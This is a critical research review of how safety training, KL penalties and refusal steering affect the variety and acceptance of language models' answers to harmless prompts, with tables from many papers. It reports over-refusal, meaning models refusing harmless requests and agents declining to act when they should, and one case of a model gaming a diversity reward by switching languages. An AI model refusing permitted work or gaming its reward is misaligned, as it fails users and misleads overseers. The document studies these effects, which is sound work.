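*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) combines the same two terms with adversarial training. At the start of each round, the method learns 64 disturbances to the model's internal activations, each pushing the model towards complying with harmful requests in a different way, such as by role-playing or writing code. It then trains the model to refuse despite them. The KL term applies to harmless prompts paired with the original model's answers.

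The KL term in the published formula compares the undisturbed original model with the new model while one of the disturbances is active. The formula has no term for the new model without a disturbance, which is the version users will get. A model that stays close to the original under a strong disturbance probably stays close without one, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 ordinary ones from UltraChat (a collection of synthetic conversations) and 1,000 harmless ones that sound alarming from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. The table compares each original model with its trained version. The jailbreak score is an average over seven kinds of attack, and a lower score is safer. Accuracy is an average over three benchmarks of questions with right answers.

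| Model | Jailbreak score | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Accuracy | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 → 4.1 | 5.6% → 12.5% | 79.4% → 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 → 4.2 | 10.0% → 19.5% | 63.9% → 63.1% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 → 5.3 | 1.2% → 4.2% | 58.1% → 57.3% | 48.5% |

The paper concludes that the method improves robustness while maintaining low over-refusal and preserving utility. The claim of low over-refusal mostly holds in comparison with four rival training methods, which refused more OR-Bench prompts on Qwen and Llama, though three of the four refused fewer on Mistral. Compared with the original models, however, over-refusal about doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral, even though the training data included other OR-Bench prompts.

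The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares two models' answers to ordinary instructions. A rate near 50% means the judge liked the two sets of answers about equally. An unchanged model would score 50%, but so would one that gave entirely different answers of the same quality.

The paper measures the diversity of the harmful answers that the disturbances elicit, to show that the training covers many kinds of attack. It groups the answers by meaning with sentence embeddings and calculates the entropy of the groups for each prompt. Running the same code on several answers to each UltraChat prompt, before and after training, would have tested whether harmless answers kept their variety. The paper also reports no held-out KL, and none of its experiments removes the KL term to show how much it helped.

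### How far the protection reaches

A developer can put only a few thousand harmless prompts in the penalty, but users will send millions of others. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied how well a small set of examples protects behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless conversation to try to stop it from becoming misaligned on other subjects. Safety training with a penalty similarly teaches the model to refuse while using a small set of examples to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

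Mixing the 300 examples into the training data did not prevent the wider damage. Giving them more weight prevented it, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. Penalising KL divergence from the initial model on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs among the seven methods tested, and DPO gave the other. None of the seven avoided the trade-off.

A commenter on the post was surprised that the penalty did so much better than mixing. The surprise is reasonable. Averaged over answers from p, −log q(answer) equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant, so training on examples that the initial model wrote has the same goal as the KL penalty, with more noise. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the initial model didn't write the 300 answers, so mixing them in taught it a different way of answering. The gain that Multiverse's team saw from replacing SafeChain's answers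 fits this explanation, but Azarbal and colleagues don't test the explanation.

A second experiment used a small Gemma model, trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users always proposed the right answer. The model got better at mathematics, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Examples in which the assistant corrects a user about greatest common divisors stopped this on the same kind of problem, but examples on more distant subjects, such as capital cities, did not. The results varied widely between training runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

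They also built a toy version of the problem by training a Gemma model to choose a point's colour from its position and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals or positive emotions. When they retrained the model to swap the colours for positive emotions only, its accuracy on the other categories fell to zero. Adding examples with one food word restored the right colour for that word but for few others. Adding examples with five words from one category also improved accuracy on other categories, but negative emotions, the category closest to positive emotions, recovered slowest.

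The toy experiment adds correct examples instead of a KL penalty. The original model gave the right colour every time, so correct examples are also samples from it, and both methods train the model to keep its original answers. The result is therefore fair evidence about KL penalties, at least for a task this simple. It suggests that in safety training, the harmless prompts most like the harmful ones are the hardest to protect from drift.

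The results in *Safety for Whom?* are consistent with this. One matched comparison, run on Qwen3-8B and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tested a KL term that covered only general SafeChain prompts against one that also covered 5,000 harmless political questions. The held-out political questions came from an earlier version of the same prompt generator.

| Model | Harmless prompts in the KL term | Refused: held-out harmless political questions | Refused: XSTest safe prompts |
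|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | General and political | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill | General | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill | General and political | 28.7% | 19.2% |

Penalizing drift on harmless political questions helped prevent refusals of other harmless political questions but had almost no effect on XSTest results. Penalizing drift on general prompts did not stop the model from refusing harmless political questions, which are the most similar to what it had learned to refuse. In another version, which used general prompts that Qwen3-8B had answered itself, the model refused only 3% of XSTest's safe prompts but 31% of the harmless political questions. A developer who checked only XSTest would have concluded that over-refusal was hardly a problem.

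Even the good figures for political questions may be optimistic, because the test questions came from the same kind of generator as the training questions and the team had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the two sets. None of the figures measures whether the political answers changed in content.

### Steering that should leave harmless activations alone

Activation steering can also include a constraint on harmless prompts. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Ordinary refusal steering adds a fixed list r, the average difference between the activations on prompts that the model refuses and on prompts that it answers:

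h′ = h + λr,

where h is the activations and λ sets the strength. Because this happens on every prompt, the model refuses harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found that the plain version cut the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 92.4% to 4.0%.

AlphaSteer replaces r with Δh, where Δ is a matrix calculated from examples. It first finds the directions in which the activations of harmless prompts are close to zero (the "null space" of the harmless activations), and restricts Δ to respond only to those directions. Within that limit, it chooses Δ so that Δh is close to r for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, Δh should be close to zero, and the model should behave as before.

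Suppose the activations are two numbers long. All the harmless examples look like (3, 0) or (5, 0), and the harmful ones look like (4, 2). The first number then has no effect on the matrix's output, and a second number of 2 produces a full push towards refusal. A new harmless prompt at (4, 1) would get half of that push. The guarantee therefore covers only harmless prompts whose activations resemble those of the examples. It is approximate even for the examples, because Sheng and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused.

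Their results look very good. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the average share of jailbreak attempts resisted rose from 21–48% to 92–98%. The share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and the AlpacaEval win rates were about 48%. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems changed by between −2 and +3 points. The accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per set, so these changes could easily be chance.

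Sheng and colleagues also plot the activations of harmless prompts, which hardly move as the steering gets stronger. This is a more direct measurement than a benchmark score, but the plot reduces each activation from thousands of numbers to two, and the later layers could turn a small shift into a larger change in probabilities. The main text gives one example of the answers themselves, in which the model was asked how to wrap a present neatly and began with the same words with and without steering. Sheng and colleagues report neither a KL divergence between answers nor a diversity score.

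Independent tests are less favourable. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each of several models had answered. For each request, they generated ten similar but harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. They applied AlphaSteer and counted how many of these harmless prompts the model still answered. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

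| Model | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% → 94.2% | 66.5% → 61.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% → 73.8% | 68.3% → 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8% → 94.8% | 58.4% → 48.2% |

Sheng and colleagues found almost no over-refusal on Llama 3.1 8B. In this test, it refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours, mostly those that shared the structure of a harmful request, yet it had the smallest loss on MMLU. Ranking the four models by their losses on one test gives the exact reverse of their order on the other. Four models are too few to call that a pattern, but it is a good reason not to use one test as a stand-in for the other. Mistral lost ten points on MMLU, so the steering changed its answers to at least a tenth of the questions.

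Canesse and colleagues used their own settings for the method, so their tuning may explain part of the gap. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also re-ran AlphaSteer and found losses on MMLU, worst on Qwen2.5 7B, but it proposes a competing method. Neither test is decisive alone, but together they make it hard to accept that the constraint preserves behaviour on harmless prompts in general.

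The results of CAST, an older method that adds the refusal vector only when a prompt's activations look harmful, depend heavily on its settings. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST solved none of the mathematics problems on any of the three models. They attribute this to CAST mistaking the problems for harmful requests. In Canesse and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by 26.3 points. A claim that a steering method preserves behaviour therefore applies only to the version, model and test prompts used.

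### Training with and without safety examples

None of these studies isolates how safety data affects the variety of answers to harmless prompts. That would require training an otherwise identical model without the safety examples, then sampling several answers from each model to the same harmless prompts. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no such published experiment, but it could easily have missed one in an appendix.

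The most closely related studies did not compare how varied the models' answers were. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models pretrained with and without safety measures, and reports that they performed comparably on standard benchmarks of reasoning, factual recall, common sense and mathematics. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on 100 to 2,000 safety examples and, in a separate test, with and without 100 harmless examples. It measured attack success, over-refusal and reasoning ability. Adding the harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal, while attacks still succeeded only 4.0% to 7.3% of the time.

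*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) sampled eight answers to each harmless prompt from three models, each fine-tuned with supervision at a different learning rate, and compared the average and best reward-model scores. It reports that lighter training gave more diverse answers. But all three models saw the same kind of data, so the result is about how hard to train. The measure also reflects differences in quality more than differences in ideas. Eight different fundraising suggestions with equal scores would have the same average and maximum as one of them repeated eight times.

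The missing experiment also needs a control, because fine-tuning can cause drift on unrelated prompts even without safety examples, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with code. An evaluator who compared the model only before and after safety training would attribute all of that drift to the safety examples. The control should be trained on the same harmless data for the same number of steps, but without refusals, to measure how much drift occurs anyway. If its answers were as far from the original model's as the safety-trained model's were, the safety examples would not be the cause, but the claim that harmless answers had stayed the same would still be false.

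## Preference training said to keep or restore varied answers

Several research groups say that preference training, which often includes safety examples, can keep a model's answers to harmless prompts varied or restore variety that earlier training removed. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know which reference model the researchers used and whether they measured divergence from it, measured variety within and across prompts, scored meaning as well as wording, and compared models at equal answer quality.

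### Six methods and a misleading average

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm's instructions. They trained it further with four methods, each on the same mixture of general and safety preference data: PPO (the reinforcement-learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF), DPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and has no reference model). They also tested the supervised model and best-of-16 sampling with PPO's reward model.

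The supervised model is a good reference for the effect of preference training as a whole, but not for the effect of adding safety preferences, which Janiak and colleagues say their set-up isolates. The later training also included general preferences, and they report no version trained on the general data alone.

They sampled 16 answers to each harmless prompt and computed the embedding distance, an NLI score and the EAD wording score. The table gives the embedding distances at T = 1 and the share of harmful BeaverTails requests that got an unsafe answer.

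| Model | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaEval | Sequential instructions | Reddit summaries | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.211 | 0.370 | 58% |
| PPO | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.209 | 0.340 | 18% |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.362 | 11% |
| KTO | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.346 | 29% |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.212 | 0.375 | 42% |

DPO and KTO made answers less varied in meaning, but PPO's variety score rose on two of the four test sets and barely moved on a third. These results only partly support Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that every method except ORPO reduced variety. Greater safety gains also didn't consistently come with greater losses of variety. PPO cut unsafe answers by more than two-thirds and lost little variety, while KTO was less safe than PPO and lost a third of its embedding distance on AlpacaEval. These are single training runs, so the ranking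 of methods could change with another random seed.

The paper also claims that the methods look similar when the diversity scores are averaged. But for KTO on AlpacaEval, the average obscures a loss of diversity, because the embedding distance fell from 0.288 to 0.195 while the wording score rose from 0.764 to 0.805, partly offsetting the drop.

The published averages also don't follow the method in the text, which is to average all three scores. At T = 1, the averages for the three sets of instructions leave out the NLI score and equal the mean of the embedding and wording scores, apart from one apparent misprint. The averages for Reddit summaries at that temperature equal *one minus* that mean, so a higher average means less variety. PPO has the highest published average on summaries (0.416, against 0.391 for the supervised model), although it scored lowest of the five models on both wording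 and meaning.

Best-of-16 has the same published averages as the supervised model on nearly every test set, but the detailed tables leave its diversity scores blank. It seems nobody measured them, so the averages aren't evidence that best-of-16 keeps its answers to a single prompt varied.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Janiak and colleagues wrote that adjusting the temperature could largely mitigate the effect of alignment on diversity. In the 2026 version they wrote "partially offset", which is closer to the evidence. They tried only temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and the higher one raises the supervised model's scores too. At a temperature of 1.0, the KTO model's answers are still less varied than the supervised model's, and they didn't test whether a higher temperature would close the gap without spoiling the answers.

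The only divergence figure is an upper limit. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep the KL below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. They don't say whether the figure is per answer, but if it is, the limit guarantees very little. Even below it, PPO's false refusals on AlpacaEval rose from 1.4% to 5.2% at T = 1, though they didn't rise at T = 0.1.

### Putting base-model answers back into the training data

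Samuel, Chang and Iyyer work with finished chat models and try to undo the narrowing of their answers. In one example, they asked Qwen3-4B for a monster and a short backstory for an underground game world. All ten samples described a translucent child spirit, with names like Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith. Each answer was acceptable on its own, but a game designer who asked ten times would get only one idea.

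The base model still produces other ideas, but often in a form that nobody would want from an assistant. In Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, the method, ReDiPO, turns those ideas into preference data:

1. Sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model for each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts.
2. Have the instruct model rewrite each base answer in its own style, keeping the subject.
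3. Discard answers that an AI judge calls unsafe, or that a reward model scores well below the instruct model's average.
4. Score each remaining answer by its embedding distance from the most similar other answer to the prompt.
5. Pair up answers with similar rewards, mark the more distinctive one as preferred, and keep the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps.
6. Train the instruct model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

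The table shows the average number of meaningfully different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench. DivPO, an earlier method, also considers diversity when choosing DPO pairs but doesn't add base-model answers.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Plain DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

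These gains in variety, of 134%, 33% and 44% over the instruct models, are well supported, at least on this benchmark. They are far outside the margins of error from resampling the prompts, and a change in answer length doesn't explain them, because the answers stayed about as long as before.

The results mostly support the claim that ReDiPO preserves safety and helpfulness. The rate of harmful answers to direct harmful requests from HarmBench fell on all three models (from 4.2% to 2.9% on Qwen), but the error margins overlap, so this is better evidence that safety didn't get worse than that it improved. Scores for conversation quality and for difficult real-world prompts changed little. However, Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, and Samuel and colleagues mention only the other two models when they say that ReDiPO preserves or improves IFEval accuracy.

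Safety also seems to depend on the training prompts. To compare ReDiPO with a rival method, DDPO, Samuel and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on creative-writing prompts from DDPO's data. DDPO produced more varied answers (6.83 against 5.88), but its rate of harmful answers rose to 29.6%. ReDiPO's rate was 7.5%, still above the instruct model's 4.2%. A developer who ran ReDiPO after safety training would therefore have to repeat the safety tests.

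Samuel and colleagues describe the pairs as matched in quality, but the matching is loose, since rewards within a pair can differ by up to 6 points. On the scale most reward models use, a 6-point gap means the better answer would win more than 99% of comparisons. If their reward model uses that scale, some pairs teach the model to prefer a clearly worse answer because it is unusual. The filter in step 3 reduces this problem. They chose the limit by looking at the spread of scores, which is reasonable, but a tighter limit would give a cleaner test of the idea.

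The rewriting step also loses some of the content it is meant to preserve. A manual check of 30 rewrites per model found that the subject was at least partly kept in 93% of cases for Olmo and 87% for Llama, but only 70% for Qwen, which had the largest gain. Some of Qwen's new variety may therefore come from the rewriting rather than the base model.

### Why more variety is not a match

Samuel and colleagues write that ReDiPO recovers most of the diversity lost in instruction tuning. Measured by the number of different answers, ReDiPO closes 55% of the gap between the instruct and base models on Qwen, 72% on Olmo and 62% on Llama. This count doesn't show whether the answers are the same ones the base model gave, or whether they appear in the same proportions.

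In an invented example, three models suggest a name for a grey cat.

| Name | Base | Instruct | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokey | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Misty | 25% | 14% | 20% |
| Ash | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Pebble | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| Earl Grey | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Different names in ten answers | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

The retrained model has more than recovered the lost variety, since its count is higher than the base model's. But its distribution of answers matches neither the base model's nor the instruct model's. KL(reference‖retrained) is 0.19 with the base model as reference and 0.93 with the instruct model. Earl Grey went from 1% to 20%, compared with 5% for the base model.

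ReDiPO aims to produce more ideas, so this isn't a defect. DPO's theoretical optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with how strongly that answer is preferred in the training data, and here the preferred answers are the ones that differ from the rest. An answer gets that boost for being unusual, whether the base model gave it often or almost never. The model should therefore fail the flat log-ratio test against the instruct model by design, and nothing in the training objective pulls it towards the base model's proportions.

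Suppose a safety step removed wine tastings from a model's suggestions for the village sports club, and ReDiPO then taught the model to suggest sponsored silences. The model would offer as many different ideas as before, so a developer could truthfully report that variety had recovered, even though the model still never suggested wine tastings. A two-sample test comparing answers from before the safety step with answers from after ReDiPO could detect this change.

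### Rewarding variety and quality together

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly instead of inferring it from pairs of answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DARLING, in which the model writes eight answers to a prompt and a trained classifier groups those with equivalent meaning. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. For example, if two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug", those two score 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING multiplies the diversity score by a reward model's quality score and uses GRPO to train the model on the product.

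On average, an idea that makes up 80% of a model's answers has a diversity score of 0.2, and one that makes up 20% has a score of 0.8. If the two are equally good, the rarer one gets four times the reward and becomes more common. The reward therefore pushes equally good ideas towards equal shares, much as MARA does, rather than towards the reference proportions.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama instruct models on 10,000 real chat prompts. "Win rate" below means the AlpacaEval score, corrected for answer length.

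| Model | Win rate | Different answers | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO on quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| GRPO on quality alone | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

The wording score is almost useless for detecting when answers become less varied in meaning. Training the 8B model on quality alone removed three-fifths of its different answers, but the share of distinct word sequences fell by only about one percentage point. The same training made the 70B model's wording more varied even though its answers became less varied in meaning.

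Li and colleagues also tried rewarding distinct four-word sequences instead of the classifier's groups. The 8B model then gave 3.59 different answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. In competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B learned to raise its wording score by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and it solved slightly fewer problems on a single attempt than with no diversity reward (22.5% against 23.4%). With the classifier, it solved 26.9% on a single attempt, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts was 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for training on correctness alone, so some of the extra variety helped solve problems.

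The 8B model's count of different answers hardly changed between the instruct model and DARLING (5.28 and 5.49). Li and colleagues say that the method preserves the original model's diversity, which is accurate for the count. But on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 7.1% to 68.8%, so the answers must have changed a great deal. A developer who checked only the count might miss this change.

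Their 70B model example shows the same thing. A user asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet and adds that they don't need the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, the answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a few sentences of unwanted justification. The new answers are more varied and arguably more useful, but none of them is Amazon. Four samples are too few to estimate the new probability of Amazon, but they are enough to rule out a model that still gives that answer nearly every time.

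Preserving the number of different answers also depended on removing a step in standard GRPO that divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. When eight answers are almost equally good, this division magnifies tiny and mostly random differences between their scores. With the division left in, the 8B model gave only 3.35 different answers despite the diversity reward, down from the 5.28 it started with. Removing the division raised this to 5.49.

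DARLING passes the equal-quality check better than most methods. Li and colleagues ran each model at several temperatures, and DARLING's curve lay above both GRPO's and the original model's at both sizes. Their diversity measure isn't independent enough, because they trained their reward classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier. The model may have learned the scoring classifier's mistakes, which people could check by reading a sample of the answers. The evaluation also has no safety benchmark, so it can't show whether harmful answers became more common.

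### Giving each answer a role

In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a University of Washington team trains a model to answer the same request in different ways. The training code starts the system prompt with one of six labels, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and the model answers each request once per role. The reward for each answer is based on its quality, plus a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. The bonus applies only if the answer passes a quality threshold, set for each prompt from five answers by the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and odd formatting, and a KL term discourages drift from the original model.

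The title comes from a test in which the team asked for a shade of blue 100 times. The original Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades, and the trained model gave 40 when the roles were switched on. On a held-out set of open-ended chat prompts, the average embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The team reports that with the roles switched off, accuracy on seven standard benchmarks increased from 62.9% to 73.2%.

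The six answers come from six different system prompts, so the diversity score is closer to Kirk and colleagues' across-prompt score with the request held fixed, as with the simulated individuals in the colour experiment. A model that gave one fixed answer per role would score well, even though a user who picked one role and pressed "try again" might see no variety. The main results include no diversity score for the ordinary mode without roles, which is how most people would use the model.

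Part of the gain comes from the prompts rather than the training. The team reports that the trained model's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's when both were given the same roles. If that comparison uses the chat prompts, the roles alone roughly doubled the original model's score, from 0.132 to about 0.27, and training added the rest.

The claim that dropping the roles "recovers the base model's standard behavior" is hard to accept. Without roles, the score rose from 22.2% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 48.4% to 73.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The TruthfulQA increase means that the model changed its answers to at least 35.7% of the questions. These changes may be good, but they are large. Comparing the model's probabilities with the original model's on ordinary prompts would show how far they extend.

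The team's chart of quality against diversity plots the variety of answers to open-ended chat prompts, with roles on, against accuracy on the benchmarks, with roles off, so it doesn't compare the models at equal quality. A model could write six irrelevant replies to a chat prompt and still be near the top of the chart if it answered the benchmark questions correctly. This seems to matter most when the model reasons before answering. In that setting, the embedding distance on chat prompts reached 0.909, which means that two answers to the same request were nearly as different as unrelated texts, and the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

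The printed examples show why someone should read the answers as well as score their variety. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The roles gave five other titles, four of which were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. All four are real books, but *The Night Fire* probably doesn't appear often on such lists, and the titles look more like variations on a phrase than independent choices.

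The team also retrained Qwen3-8B with DARLING on two sets of prompts. Average embedding distance over four benchmarks rose from 0.164 to 0.229 with one set and 0.312 with the other, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 77.9% and 63.5%, respectively. This drop is much worse than anything in the original paper, which measured chat quality with win rates and didn't report these tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

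When researchers rerun a rival method as a baseline, the result is weak evidence on its own, because they usually tune it less carefully than their own method. Results for DivPO have varied widely between tests. It increased variety in the University of Washington tests, reduced the number of different answers by about 18% in those of Li and colleagues, and made little difference in those of Samuel and colleagues. The models, training data and scores all differed, so these results can't be used to rank the methods. A claim that one method beats another by some percentage deserves little weight until an outside group repeats the result.

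### Separating the two halves of the KL penalty

These methods add a signal for diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the penalty instead. RLHF gives both parts of the KL penalty the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues keep β for the part that favours answers the reference model already finds likely, and give the part that spreads probability its own weight, α:

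J(q) = E_q[r] + β · E_q[log p] − α · E_q[log q].

Collecting terms as for the ordinary objective gives the optimum

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives RLHF. A larger α reduces the effect of reward differences and acts like a higher temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and 60% of people prefer the first. The reward model then scores the first answer higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. With α and β both at 0.1, the first answer ends up with 98% of the probability. With α at 0.5, it gets 69%, and with α at 1 it gets 60%, which matches the share of people who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues call the last case proportional representation.

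They found that a setting between the two extremes worked best. One reason is that some disagreement between raters is error. In the human preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and a smaller α acts like a majority vote that cancels some of the noise. Setting α = 1 could also make a model less safe. If raters mistakenly preferred a harmful answer in a fifth of comparisons with a safe one, and the reference model gave the two equally often, a model trained perfectly at α = 1 would give the harmful answer a fifth of the time.

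With a yes/no reward, the formula keeps acceptable answers in their reference proportions only if α equals β. Setting α to twice β takes the square root of the reference probabilities before rescaling, which makes rare answers more common, as does the entropy bonus studied by GX-Chen and colleagues. Setting β to twice α squares them, which sharpens the distribution as in the earlier five-answer example. A developer who raised β alone to keep the model close to its reference would therefore narrow its answers. To avoid this, α has to rise with β.

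### Which checks each method has had

For the first check, the formula shows that even perfect training on the objective of Slocum and colleagues changes the proportions of harmless answers unless α equals β. The table covers the trained models. PPO, DARLING and the role-based method all have a KL term in their objectives, so their training code could have recorded an estimate of the divergence with almost no extra computation. Measuring it on harmless prompts outside the training set would have taken a little more work.

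| Method | Reference model | Divergence from the reference | Within or across prompts | Meaning or wording | Equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO | Supervised model before preference training | A ceiling for PPO only | Within | Both | No |
| ReDiPO | Instruct model, with the base model for comparison | Not reported | Within | Meaning | Loosely, when choosing training pairs |
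| DARLING | Instruct model (base model for mathematics) | Not reported | Within | Both | Yes, over several temperatures |
| Role-based training | Original Qwen3-8B (also Llama and GLM models) | Not reported | Across six roles for one request | Meaning | No, because quality and variety come from different prompts |

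## Refusals of harmless requests in benchmarks and deployed systems

The companies that run chat assistants publish even less about the variety of harmless answers than these research groups do. They mostly report the over-refusal rate, which researchers often measure with XSTest and OR-Bench. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), XSTest has 250 safe prompts that researchers wrote by hand in ten categories. OR-Bench has 80,000, which software generated in ten categories that models often reject. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that OR-Bench also has a smaller set of hard prompts for strong models, and some toxic prompts so that a model can't look good by answering everything.

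The simplest way to identify refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), this search found only 46 of the 80 refusals that an independent judge identified among 160 answers. It missed answers that declined indirectly, such as by objecting that the request perpetuates a stereotype. About half of the misses came from the two strongest steering settings, where the model's text had broken down, so the search probably works better on ordinary answers. Papers that follow XSTest's own protocol, such as *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), use GPT-4o as the judge instead.

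### Recent rates

Developers report low refusal rates on harmless requests. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The summaries of the 2026 cards describe over-refusal without giving rates. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". It claims that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

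Outside tests in a single field can find much higher refusal rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless ones, Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Sonnet 5 refused 37. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, which cover many subjects and other models.

Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design. Each task appeared three times, applied to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or similar target. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests. This range shows how much companies disagree about what to refuse, but the rates don't measure over-refusal, because two-thirds of the requests involved some risk. On a subset of 36 requests, changing the system prompt shifted the two Claude models' refusal rates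 by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of three other companies' models by between 27 and 87.

Agents, which take actions as well as answer prompts, may hold back more often. The 30 model configurations in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) declined to act in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should not have. But about half of the benchmark's cases are designed to provoke excessive caution, so the 28.1% rate is a poor guide to ordinary work.

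### How refusal training attaches refusal to harmless wording

Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a request that begins "Can you help me" and asks for a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but the training makes the model more likely to refuse after any part of the request, including the polite opening and the wish to make a video. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

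In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. The researchers then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, to refuse the original requests. Its refusal rate on the rewritten requests rose from 3.6% to 100%.

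That result means little by itself, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data perfectly by refusing everything. When Xue and colleagues added harmless examples to the training data, the model refused 71% of the rewritten requests, but only 45% of looser versions that left out more of the original details. This is better evidence for triggers, because the model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training examples. In a separate test, the harmless prompts that Llama 2 refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal activations than the ones it answered.

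Their remedy is to add the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. General harmless examples differ from the harmful ones in style and subject, so a model can learn to separate them without learning what makes a request harmful. The rewritten requests largely prevent this. The table compares 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions, again on the Llama 3 model.

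| Test | Before training | With general instructions | With rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
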